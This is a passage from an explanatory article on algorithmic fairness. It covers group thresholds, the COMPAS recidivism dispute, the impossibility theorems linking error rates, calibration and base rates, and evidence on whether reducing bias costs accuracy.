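With λ at 0, fairness does not count and training picks Model 1. With λ at 0.2, it picks Model 2. The switch happens at about 0.13, where a 15-point reduction in the gap is worth 2 points of error. Choosing λ therefore means deciding how many extra mistakes a smaller gap is worth. A developer can instead set a firm limit, such as a maximum gap of 5 points, which involves the same judgement but may be easier for managers to discuss.

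In a variant called adversarial training, a second model predicts people's group from the first model's outputs, and the first model is penalised whenever the prediction is right. The Oliver Wyman consultants report that an unnamed British insurer used this approach and cut premiums for four out of five applicants. This is weak evidence of fairness because they do not say who the remaining fifth were or what happened to their premiums.

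### Different thresholds for different groups

Hardt and his co-authors change how an organisation uses a model's scores, without changing the model itself. Their simpler standard, equal opportunity, requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. A lender can achieve this by setting a separate score threshold for each group.

Equalised odds is harder, because people who would default must also have the same chance in each group. Suppose the lender's scores are less informative for group B, and its best threshold there accepts 75% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would default. In group A, a threshold that accepts 75% of repayers accepts only 12.5% of defaulters. No single threshold for A matches both of B's figures, but a lottery can:

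| Group A | Would repay, accepted | Would default, accepted |
|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 50% | 5% |
| Low threshold | 100% | 55% |
| Accept above the high threshold, toss a coin between the two | 75% | 30% |

The groups now have equal error rates, but only because the lender has made its decisions about group A worse. Two applicants from A with the same score may also get different answers. Many people would find this hard to defend, even though it satisfies a widely used definition of fairness.

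The researchers applied these rules to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. They imagined a lender that profits if at least 82% of its borrowers do not default, and compared its profit under each rule with the highest possible profit.

| Rule | What is the same for each race | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | The score needed for a loan | 99.3% |
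| Equal opportunity | The acceptance rate of people who would not default | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | That rate, and the acceptance rate of people who would default | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | The acceptance rate of all applicants | 69.8% |

Among people who would not have defaulted, the race-blind rule gave loans to a much smaller share of Black people than of White or Asian people. Statistical parity reversed this pattern. The profit figures are illustrative, because the study counted a default on any of a person's accounts, and the chance of default on a new loan was much lower.

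Hardt and his co-authors argue that equal opportunity also gives lenders more reason to improve their predictions. Under a race-blind rule, the harm from poor predictions falls on the people who are wrongly refused loans, whereas equal opportunity shifts more of it to the lender. But a lender can respond by becoming more cautious with everybody instead. In the credit data, equalised odds made loans slightly harder to get for people in every group who would have repaid.

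They recommend trying to avoid bias first, by choosing a reliable outcome to predict and investing in better features and data. They recommend adjusting thresholds only when that is no longer an option.

### The correction needs a target

The employer had hired 60% of the men and 20% of the women. Reweighing gave both groups the same hiring rate, 40%. Whether that is an improvement depends on the reasons for the original gap, which are not in the records.

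Friedler and his co-authors distinguish between what an organisation wants to know and what it can observe. A university may care about an applicant's determination, but it can only observe something like a questionnaire score. To get from one to the other, it has to make an assumption, and they describe two:

- **"What you see is what you get."** The data show people more or less as they are. If so, the university can be fair by treating applicants with similar records similarly, even if it admits groups at different rates.
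- **"We're all equal."** The groups do not differ in the quality that matters, so any difference in the data is a distortion. If so, the university should give the groups similar outcomes.

A correction based on a wrong assumption about whether groups really differ causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. Equalising outcomes disadvantages the better-qualified group if the groups do differ, while treating the data as accurate disadvantages the group that the data underrate if they don't. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of a model trained on arrests. If the police arrest one group more often than another for the same crime, the model could lead to longer sentences for that group even though it reoffends no more than the other.

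Data usually can't show which assumption is right, because the true quality is hidden. Hardt and his co-authors describe two imaginary lenders. One uses something like the language an applicant speaks at home, which predicts repayment only because it reveals the applicant's group. The other uses wealth, which directly determines repayment but differs between groups. Only the first seems to be profiling people. Yet the example is built so that scores, outcomes and group membership have exactly the same statistical relationships in both cases, so any fairness measure calculated from those three things gives the same result for both lenders.

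The second assumption can also be a moral position. Aliyah, the applicant from the underfunded school, lacked some of the skills the employer wanted. Somebody can accept this and still think employers should treat her group as equal, because its members were not responsible for the difference. Evidence about skills could refute the factual version of "we're all equal" but not the moral one.

The assumptions that groups are equal and that the data are accurate are both extremes. Groups may differ somewhat while the data exaggerate the difference, as Friedler and colleagues acknowledge. Equalising the groups' results would then overcorrect, while making no correction would leave some of the distortion in place. An organisation therefore has to estimate how large the distortion is, perhaps by checking a sample of cases with a more accurate measure.

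Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell apply a similar distinction to fairness measures in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*. As HeiCAD, a German university's AI centre, explains it, a measure is "bias-preserving" if a model that copied its labels perfectly would always pass, and "bias-transforming" if that model might fail.

In the hiring example, a model that perfectly reproduced past decisions would again choose 60% of the men and 20% of the women. Measured against those decisions, it would make no errors for either sex, so it would satisfy equalised odds, but it would fail statistical parity by 40 percentage points. Equalised odds is therefore bias-preserving, and statistical parity is bias-transforming.

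Hardt and colleagues consider the same property an advantage. They think a fairness measure should never penalise perfect predictions, because a lender that knew exactly who would repay could hardly be accused of discrimination. Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming measures because they believe European equality law aims to change unequal conditions as well as prevent new discrimination.

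Much of this disagreement depends on what the labels record. There is a case for copying repayment labels, because they record what the borrower did, but hiring labels record what the employer did, so copying them repeats any prejudice the employer had. Even accurate repayment records reflect unequal wealth, but statistical parity can harm the people it is supposed to help if it leads a lender to give them loans they can't repay. Baumann likewise identifies cases in which fairness constraints make some subgroups significantly worse off.

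### Do corrections work on new data?

Developers usually judge a correction on data similar to what they used to create it. Narla tested group thresholds more widely, using 21 combinations of model and dataset in eight evaluations that included criminal justice, lending, health and education. Two of the evaluations used the same law school records. The aim in the main test was statistical parity.

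The thresholds helped most when the original gap between groups was large. Gaps above 20 points shrank in 9 of 14 cases. Gaps below 5 points grew in 3 of 4 cases, although the largest resulting gap was only about 3 points.

Most of the failures with large gaps were measurement problems. In one test, a few tiny groups determined the result, including one with a single member. When Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 people, the thresholds helped in 13 of the 14 cases.

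The remaining failure arose because Narla chose the thresholds using the same records that had trained the model. The model had practically memorised those records, so its scores were far more accurate for them than for new people. On new students, the correction increased the gap between the sexes from 23.5 points to 36.3. When Narla chose the thresholds using records the model had not seen, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

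Even a successful correction can have unintended effects. One lending model originally flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. After the correction, the rates were almost equal, but the model flagged about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4%, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. The software's method of choosing thresholds, which also changed the weight given to different errors, may have caused part of the increase.

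*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested eight methods for correcting bias on tabular data, such as loan and court records. All of them tended to raise the selection rate of the disadvantaged group and lower that of the advantaged group. Earlier research on images and text more often found that corrections closed gaps by making performance worse for both groups.

Corrections may also weaken when a system moves to a different population. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) used census data to predict income across American states. Models corrected by adjusting their outputs and models corrected by constraining their training both drifted from their fairness targets as the racial mix of the state changed. A national company could therefore meet its target on average while missing it in many places where it operates.

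Some apparent changes in a model's bias are only sampling noise. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) trained a model once, then repeatedly measured its fairness on samples of 1,000 people, and the results varied widely on some datasets. Even if a model accepts exactly half of each of two groups, an audit of 500 people from each will show a gap of more than 6 percentage points by chance about one time in 20.

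Methods for correcting bias may work less well in practice than in controlled tests. *FairSelect* (2026) found that corrections worked as intended on artificial data designed to suit them, but their effects on clinical data depended heavily on the setting. Combining several methods generally produced larger average improvements than using one.

A correction designed to meet one standard of fairness may also fail to meet another. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) examined how much refused loan applicants would have to change, for example by earning more or borrowing less, to be accepted. Reweighing the training data did not reliably equalise that effort between groups. Resampling that gave more weight to disadvantaged applicants near the threshold did better, possibly because it gave the model more examples of people who were nearly accepted.

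## Why can't every kind of fairness be satisfied at once?

A correction that meets one standard of fairness sometimes misses another because nobody designed it to meet both, but in other cases no correction could. Researchers worked out why in 2016, during a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, based on more than 100 facts that include age, sex and criminal history but not race. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The investigative news organisation ProPublica compared the county's scores with its criminal records in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in May 2016. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would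 reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 45% | 349/1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 532/1,901 = 28% | 461/966 = 48% |
| Precision | 1,369/2,174 = 63% | 505/854 = 59% |
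| Base rate | 1,901/3,696 = 51% | 966/2,454 = 39% |

ProPublica concluded from two error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to score above 4. Among people who did reoffend, White defendants were more likely to score low.

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the tool was equally accurate for both races, because about six in ten of the people it flagged in each group reoffended. The individual scores supported this. In the Washington Post article *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) reported that 60% of White defendants and 61% of Black defendants who scored 7 reoffended.

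Some critics thought a score of 5 was too low to count as a prediction of reoffending. But when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above, the false positive rate was three times as high for Black defendants as for White ones. Both sides had calculated their figures correctly, but they disagreed about which ones measured the tool's fairness.

### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sets of figures are connected by an equation:

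FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

FPR is the false positive rate, p is the base rate and PPV is precision. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of true cases that the model catches, or 1 minus the false negative rate. The equation follows from counting people:

1. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the model catches pN × TPR of them.
2. Precision determines how many wrong flags accompany each right one, which is (1 − PPV)/PPV. If precision is 80%, there is one wrong flag for every four right ones.
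3. Multiplying these two numbers gives the false positives. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who lack the outcome gives the false positive rate.

If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate, the only part of the equation that can differ is p/(1 − p), so their false positive rates must differ whenever their base rates do.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 500 in group A and 200 in group B would reoffend. In both groups, a model flags 80% of the people who would reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags would reoffend.

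| | Group A | Group B | Group B, with A's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 | 160 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% | 160/800 = 20% |
| Precision | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% | 160/320 = 50% |

The last column shows the effect of equalising error rates by raising B's false positive rate to 20%. The model wrongly flags another 120 people, and only half of the flags in group B are now correct.

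Lowering A's false positive rate to 5% while keeping precision at 80% would let the model wrongly flag only 25 people and correctly flag only 100, so it would miss 400 of A's 500 reoffenders. Chouldechova similarly calculated that in Broward County, giving Black defendants the same false positive rate as White defendants, at equal precision, would raise Black defendants' false negative rate from 28% to about 70%.

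She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ, for example by using a separate cut-off for each group. She later reinterpreted the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often about Black and White defendants. Precision stayed at 59% for White defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants, according to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, published that December. Northpointe could have objected that a flag now meant something different for each race.

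### The theorem and its two exceptions

Chouldechova's equation applies to yes-or-no predictions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** This is the stricter version, in which a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People who lack the outcome have the same average score in each group.
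- **Balance for the positive class.** People who have the outcome have the same average score in each group.

The balance conditions apply the idea of equal error rates to scores. The theorem is that all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

The main idea of the proof takes a few lines. Let x be the average score of people who lack the outcome and y the average score of people who have it. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of people who have the outcome. For groups A and B, this gives

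500x + 500y = 500

800x + 200y = 200.

The first equation means y = 1 − x. Substituting this into the second gives 600x = 0, so x is 0 and y is 1. Everyone who would reoffend must score 1 and everyone else must score 0, which is perfect prediction.

If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many solutions. One solution, always available but useless, is to give everybody the base rate as their score.

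The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's estimates as much as to software's, and abandoning COMPAS would not have removed the conflict.

### How much room the theorem leaves

Even under the theorem, a developer can sometimes reduce one gap without widening another. Suppose a developer first trains the model on very few people from group B. It catches only 120 of B's 200 reoffenders and wrongly flags 320 of the other 800 people. After training on more data from B, it catches 160 reoffenders and wrongly flags 160 people.

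| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Precision | 80% | 27% | 50% |

All three gaps shrink. The theorem rules out closing all of them completely, but a badly made model can be far from the point where narrowing one gap means widening another.

Approximate fairness is possible, and how close a model can get depends on the difference in base rates. If the error rates are 20% in both groups, base rates of 50% and 20% force a precision gap of 30 percentage points. With base rates of 50% and 40% the gap is 7 points, and with 50% and 45% it is 3 points, which an organisation might reasonably accept.

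Chouldechova found that allowing even a small difference in precision made a wide range of error rates possible in Broward County. Jiang and Dobriban met three fairness criteria within a set tolerance in two tests, one of which used COMPAS data. But Kleinberg and colleagues proved that as the permitted gaps approach zero, the data must approach equal base rates or perfect prediction.

The theorem also applies to the labels as recorded, so it can't show that the measured base rates are accurate. Broward's records show arrests, and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures from 2015, when American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose half the people in each group reoffend, but the police catch all of A's reoffenders and only two in five of B's. The records will show base rates of 50% and 20%. A model can be calibrated to those arrests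 and still badly underestimate how often people in B reoffend.

Researchers can also make mistakes when they assemble the records. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a processing error raised the overall reoffending rate in ProPublica's data from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also changed precision, but it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica based its accusation.

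Predicting arrests for violent crime may reduce the problem, because researchers believe these arrests reflect offending more accurately than arrests for minor drug use do. In Broward County, police arrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White ones for a new violent offence. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*) think this gap suggests a real difference in offending, which they say past discrimination helped to cause. If they are right, better records would reduce the conflict between kinds of fairness but not end it.

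### The case for a single threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel think the theorem matters less than it seems to, because they consider its criteria poor measures of fairness. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected characteristics where these help, and then usually treat equally risky people alike.

Their argument starts from costs and benefits. If a defendant has a probability r of committing a violent crime, detaining that person prevents r crimes on average. Detention is worthwhile when

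r × (benefit of preventing a crime) > (cost of detaining a person).

If society considers a violent crime four times as bad as detaining someone, it should detain people whose risk of committing one is above 25%, regardless of their race.

If courts in Broward County detained defendants whose risk exceeded 25%, the best way to equalise false positive rates would be to raise that threshold to 31% for Black defendants and lower it to 17% for White defendants. (The text of Corbett-Davies and Goel's paper reverses these two figures, but its conclusion that White defendants would face the stricter rule makes sense only in this order.) A court would then release a Black defendant with a 28% risk and detain a White defendant with a 20% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this could harm both groups, because most victims of violent crime know their attacker, so Black communities would suffer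 much of the harm from releasing riskier Black defendants.

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) estimated that requiring equal false positive rates, while still detaining 30% of defendants, would lead to 7% more violent crime by released defendants. They also estimated that 14% of those detained would be people whom a single threshold would have released.

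The most serious objection is that the model's uncertainty harms one group more than another. Under the single threshold in that study, the court would detain 32% of the Black defendants who would commit no violent crime, compared with 14% of the White ones. Those Black defendants would lose their freedom partly because they resemble others who reoffend, and the resemblance may itself result from past discrimination.

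The calculation also assumes that detention does the same harm whoever is detained. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that detaining Black defendants might do more social harm, which could justify different thresholds. The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2019) goes further and proposes judging criminal justice algorithms by their long-term effects on racial stratification, which a calculation about one defendant at a time leaves out.

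### The case for equal error rates

Nathan Srebro, one of the researchers who proposed equalised odds, told ProPublica that without equal error rates one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm. Chouldechova shows how to calculate this burden for a simple sentencing rule. If a flag adds a year to a sentence, the average extra punishment for people who would not reoffend is one year multiplied by the false positive rate. With the COMPAS rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for White defendants, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than their White counterparts.

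The same gap has a different meaning when people who are flagged get help. The US federal courts developed a risk score partly to direct support to people on supervision. In that case, missing somebody who needs support is the more worrying mistake.

Deborah Hellman, who described Aliyah's case, defends a related measure, the ratio of false positives to false negatives. She argues that equal precision bears on what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness is mainly about how the judge treats that defendant. In her view, unequal ratios are a good reason to suspect that a system is unfair, but not proof. COMPAS produced 805 false positives and 532 false negatives for Black defendants, a ratio of 1.5. For White defendants the ratio was 349 to 461, or 0.8. Its errors were therefore mostly too harsh on Black defendants and mostly too lenient on White ones.

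A model can satisfy Hellman's measure but not equalised odds. In the example with groups A and B, the original model makes 100 false positives and 100 false negatives in A, and 40 of each in B. The ratio of false positives to false negatives is 1 in both groups, but the false positive rate is 20% in A and 5% in B.

The main problem with error rates is that they can change even when the model treats no one differently. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a crackdown on minor drug offences that brings many low-risk Black people before the courts. Suppose group A has 500 defendants who would not reoffend, and the model wrongly flags 100 of them, a false positive rate of 20%. If the police then arrest another 500 people from group A who would not reoffend, and the model flags none of them, the rate falls to 10%. The model appears fairer to group A, but it still wrongly flags the same 100 people.

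A developer can also equalise error rates by making predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel gradually removed information that distinguished low-risk from high-risk Black defendants in the Broward data. The false positive rates became equal only when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than guessing, so a court using those scores would choose which Black defendants to detain almost at random.

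These examples are stronger objections to making equal error rates a target than to treating unequal ones as a warning. A large gap in error rates is still a reason for an auditor to check the labels, the features and the threshold. Hellman gives such gaps a similar role.

### The case for calibration alone

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that, of the standard statistical criteria, only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness. He supports this with a thought experiment in which people receive coins, each labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and enter one of two rooms. A predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. It treats everyone the same way and no predictor could do better, so it seems perfectly fair.

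Suppose there are 100 people in each room. In Room 1, half the coins have a 90% chance of heads and half have a 10% chance. In Room 2, the chances are 60% and 40%. These are the expected results:

| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads, landed heads | 45 | 30 |
| Predicted heads, landed tails | 5 | 20 |
| False positive rate | 5/50 = 10% | 20/50 = 40% |
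| Precision | 45/50 = 90% | 30/50 = 60% |

The labels are perfectly calibrated, but the error rates and precision differ between the groups even though the base rates are equal. If the predictor is fair, then fairness requires neither equal error rates nor equal precision. Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy every condition in the theorem, but the example shows that they don't guarantee it in practice. An accurate model may still violate some of the conditions if one group's risks are more spread out.

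Critics can object that a coin has its true chance written on it, while a person's score depends on what somebody chose to measure. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a malicious official who wants to release every White defendant. In both racial groups, 20% of people would reoffend, and the official detains anyone who scores above 30%. The official uses criminal records to score Black defendants at 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores the records of White defendants and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated in both groups, but only Black defendants are detained.

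Hedden can reply that he treats calibration as at most a necessary condition for fairness, so a calibrated score may still be unfair. But then calibration does little to help an auditor tell an honest score from a rigged one. The auditor also has to ask whether the developer left out information that would have helped one group.

Even if fairness requires calibration, the value of calibration depends on whether the label measures the right thing. The software that predicted medical costs was roughly calibrated for cost, and correcting it to reflect illness meant losing that calibration.

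Courts can reduce the harm without settling this argument. In the Washington Post, Corbett-Davies and colleagues defended calibrated scores but said the unequal errors created an obligation to explore other policies, such as replacing money bail with electronic monitoring. A false positive would then lead to monitoring instead of jail, so the still unequal false positive rates would matter less.

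### Groups within groups

Black and White defendants with the same COMPAS score reoffended at nearly the same rate, but men and women with the same score did not. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of the women and 61.2% of the men whom the tool rated high risk reoffended within two years. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5, according to Corbett-Davies and Goel. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

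Checking two characteristics separately can miss a bias against people with a particular combination of them, as with the lender that rejected every disabled woman. It can also miss a conflict between fairness measures. Suppose there are two ethnic groups, X and Y, each with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and a model has the same precision and true positive rate for all four subgroups.

| | Base rate | Precision | True positive rate | False positive rate |
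|---|---|---|---|---|
| X men | 50% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| X women | 20% | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| Y men | 20% | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| Y women | 50% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| All X, all Y, all men or all women | 35% | 80% | 80% | 10.8% |

An auditor who compares X with Y, or men with women, will find no gap on any measure. The model can satisfy all the criteria for these comparisons because the base rates are equal. Base rates differ between smaller groups such as X men and X women, so the model can't satisfy all the criteria for them. Among people who lack the outcome, it flags X men four times as often as X women.

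Closing a gap between two large groups can also create new gaps for the smaller groups within them. Suppose an employer selects 30% of men, 30% of younger women and 10% of older women. With equal numbers of younger and older women, the rate for all women is 20%. The employer lowers the threshold for all women until that rate reaches 30%, which might mean selecting 42% of younger women and 18% of older women. Men and women are now selected at the same rate, but older women are still behind, and younger women have an advantage over men that the original gap did not justify.

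Checking fairness for every combination of characteristics is difficult because the number of groups grows quickly and each group becomes small. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status make 80 groups. In a dataset of 10,000 people, the average group has 125 members. If 100 of them lack the outcome being predicted and the true false positive rate is 20%, the measured rate will often fall between 12% and 28% by chance.

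Ferrara's proposed statistical test for fairness audits adapts to group size and calculates the smallest gap the data could reveal. For some groups, that gap is so large that the audit can't show whether the model is fair to them. An organisation then has to collect more data on those groups, combine them with others or examine individual decisions by hand.

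## Does reducing bias cost accuracy?

Fairness standards can conflict with one another, and many people believe they also conflict with accuracy. If they do, every reduction in bias means more bad loans, missed diagnoses or crimes. A sound mathematical argument supports this belief, but only for accuracy measured against recorded labels, and it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost.

### Why a constraint cannot raise the best score

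Training searches a set of possible models for the one that makes the fewest errors on the data. A fairness constraint removes some models from that set. This lowers the best achievable accuracy on that data if the most accurate model is among those removed, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group A would repay a loan, and 40 of 100 in group B. A perfect model accepts those 100 people. If the lender accepts 50 from each group to meet statistical parity, it must refuse ten people in A who would repay and accept ten in B who would default, so its accuracy drops from 100% to 90%. Equalised odds would not reduce this lender's accuracy, because a perfect model makes no errors in either group.

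Real models make errors, so enforcing equalised odds usually reduces accuracy too. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2019), in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, proved that the closer a score comes to the best achievable one, the more strongly it violates both equalised odds and demographic parity.

The argument that reducing bias lowers accuracy compares the best possible models on one set of data. An organisation whose model falls short of that standard may be able to improve both fairness and accuracy, for example by collecting more data on a neglected group. A fairness constraint can also improve accuracy on new data if it stops a model from fitting quirks of its training records. Wick, Panda and Tristan mention this possibility in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), but their main objection to the argument is that the labels may be wrong.

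### When the records are wrong

Suppose 50 of 100 women are qualified for promotion, but past managers marked only 30 of those 50 as good. One model finds all 50 qualified women, and another copies the managers' records.

| | Accuracy against the records | Accuracy against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Model that finds all 50 | 80% | 100% |
| Model that copies the records | 100% | 80% |

The first model's predictions differ from the records for the 20 women whom the managers underrated. An employer that tests both models against its records will count those 20 cases as errors and conclude that the fairer model is less accurate.

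Statistical parity sets how many women the employer selects, but not which ones. Suppose half of the men are also qualified and the managers rated every man correctly. The employer would then have to select 50 women instead of 30. If the model picks the other 20 at random from the 70 women whom the managers marked down, only about six of them will be qualified, and true accuracy for the women will fall to 71%. The constraint improves accuracy over the managers' ratings only if more than half of the added women are qualified, so the model needs some evidence of ability that the managers' bias did not distort.

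Wick and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data because they needed to know the true labels. They added a chosen amount of bias to the labels, trained ordinary and fairness-adjusted models on them, and measured accuracy against both the biased and the true labels. The fairness-adjusted models were sometimes less accurate than the ordinary ones on the biased labels, but they were more accurate on the true labels, and their lead grew as the researchers added more bias. The researchers found the same pattern when they treated the reoffending records in the COMPAS data as the truth and then distorted them.

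These tests assumed that the groups were truly equal. When the researchers dropped that assumption for the COMPAS data, enforcing fairness reduced accuracy even against the "true" labels when the labels had little bias, and improved it only once they were biased enough. When the training data contained too few successful members of the protected group, two of the three fairness methods overcorrected and became unfair to everyone else, a weakness that *How to be fair?* (2024) also points out. The third method worked on these samples because it applied the fairness constraint to extra, unlabelled records that did not have this shortage.

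*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) provides some evidence from real data. It used records of 856 school pupils that included both their actual results and other people's guesses about those results, and trained models on the guesses. Making the models fairer reduced their accuracy against the guesses but increased it against the actual results. Methods that looked best when tested in the usual way, against the biased guesses, did worse against the actual results. The dataset is small, and the actual results probably contain some bias too, but few datasets have both kinds of label.

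Most employers have only the managers' ratings. To find out which model in the table they have, they would need a better measure for at least a sample of people, such as a new assessment by raters who don't know the original ratings.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

Even when the labels are right, other models are usually about as accurate as the most accurate one. For example, two models can each make 100 mistakes about 1,000 applicants, but one wrongly refuses 45 women and 15 men while the other wrongly refuses 30 of each. Researchers call this model multiplicity. It happens because features overlap, so several combinations predict the outcome about equally well, and because training involves arbitrary choices such as the model's random starting point. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* quotes Emily Black and her co-authors, who argue that there are "almost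 always" several equally accurate models for a given problem.

An organisation can therefore look for a less discriminatory alternative, which US law sometimes gives it a reason to do. A search might work like this:

1. Train many models with different features, settings and starting points.
2. Measure each one's accuracy and disparity on records kept out of training.
3. Discard any model whose accuracy is more than a chosen margin, say half a percentage point, below the best.
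4. Pick the remaining model with the smallest disparity.
5. Measure that model again on a third set of records, preferably more recent ones.

Choosing the margin in step 3 means judging how much accuracy to give up for a smaller disparity. The same question arose when an outside monitor reviewed the lender Upstart's model.

Step 5 matters because the model that comes out best in a search often does so partly by luck. Suppose 20 models all have a true gap of 8 percentage points in selection rates, and a test on 500 people from each group measures the gap with a typical error of about 3 points. If those errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would be only about 2 points. Models tested on the same people share much of the error, which usually makes this understatement smaller, but searching through hundreds of models makes it larger again.

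Searching for a fairer model also fails if none of the candidates is fair. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, trained a wide range of models for Johnson County, Kansas, which wanted to offer mental health support to people at risk of returning to jail. All the models had significant racial disparities, so picking the least unequal one would not have been enough. Changing a model's settings does little about a cause of disparity that all the models share, such as a biased label.

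The team also tried choosing the best model separately for each racial group. This worked less well for Hispanic people, who were about 11% of the population, probably because a model that looks best on a small group often does so by chance. When the researchers resampled the data so that Hispanic people made up more than 20%, the method did as well as the others.

### Four public programmes

Rodolfa and colleagues had more success with separate thresholds for each group. They tested the thresholds in four settings where a programme can help only a limited number of people or places. Three were projects with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from a fundraising site for teachers.

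| Setting | What the model selects | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County | 500 people at risk of being jailed within a year | Race |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | 500 properties likely to have a serious safety violation | Neighbourhood income |
| Support for students, El Salvador | 10,000 students at risk of dropping out | Students too old for their grade, and others |
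| Requests for classroom funding, DonorsChoose | 1,000 requests at risk of missing their target | School poverty |

The researchers measured accuracy as precision, the share of selected cases that had the predicted problem. Their fairness standard was equal opportunity, which here means that a programme reaches the same share of people who need help in each group. They chose the thresholds using records from one period and tested them on a later period, as an agency would have to do.

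Before the adjustment, the Johnson County models reached a 40% to 100% larger share of at-risk White people than of at-risk Black people. After the adjustment, the two shares were about the same. Precision changed by less than 1 percentage point in all four settings, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The programmes' small size may explain this. Equalising the groups means replacing some people near the bottom of the list with people from another group who narrowly missed it. Suppose an agency swaps 30 of its 500 places this way. If 50% of the people removed and 48% of those added would otherwise go to jail, the agency makes 0.6 fewer correct selections on average, and precision falls by 0.12 percentage points. If the model predicts so poorly for the second group that only 20% of those added would otherwise go to jail, the agency makes nine fewer correct selections, and precision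 falls by 1.8 points.

Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses of accuracy where models predict much less well for one group, or where a programme has places for many more people and must go further down the list. They also tested only one fairness standard, in settings where the people selected receive help. Their results are good evidence that a large loss of accuracy is not inevitable, but a court deciding whom to detain can't assume its own loss would be as small.

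Accuracy can depend more on the method used to reduce bias than on how strict the fairness standard is. On one census task, Defrance and colleagues tested several methods while tightening the limit on the gap in selection rates between groups. An unadjusted model was 78.8% accurate. Using a separate decision threshold for each group gave 78.9% under the loosest limit and 77.5% under the strictest. A method that alters training fell from 72.3% to 49.6%, no better than random guessing. A developer who tried only the training method might wrongly conclude that fairness itself caused the loss.

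### Fairness constraints on COMPAS

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Ignacio Cofone and Warut Khern-am-nuai argue that making COMPAS fairer need not leave society worse off, because the measured loss of accuracy comes from biased records.

The researchers trained models to reproduce COMPAS's own ratings of defendants as high or low risk. The models ranged from the most accurate to one that rated nearly equal shares of Black defendants and other defendants as high risk. Across this range, accuracy measured against the COMPAS ratings fell from 76% to 53% for Black defendants and from 82% to 78% for everyone else. The researchers then compared predictions for 1,244 people with records of who was rearrested within two years. They also repeated the exercise with equalised odds as the constraint, starting from a slightly different model.

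| | Statistical parity: before | After | Equalised odds: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 300 | 23 | 431 | 219 |
| Rated high risk, not rearrested | 90 | 3 | 141 | 39 |
| Rated low risk, rearrested | 231 | 421 | 151 | 261 |
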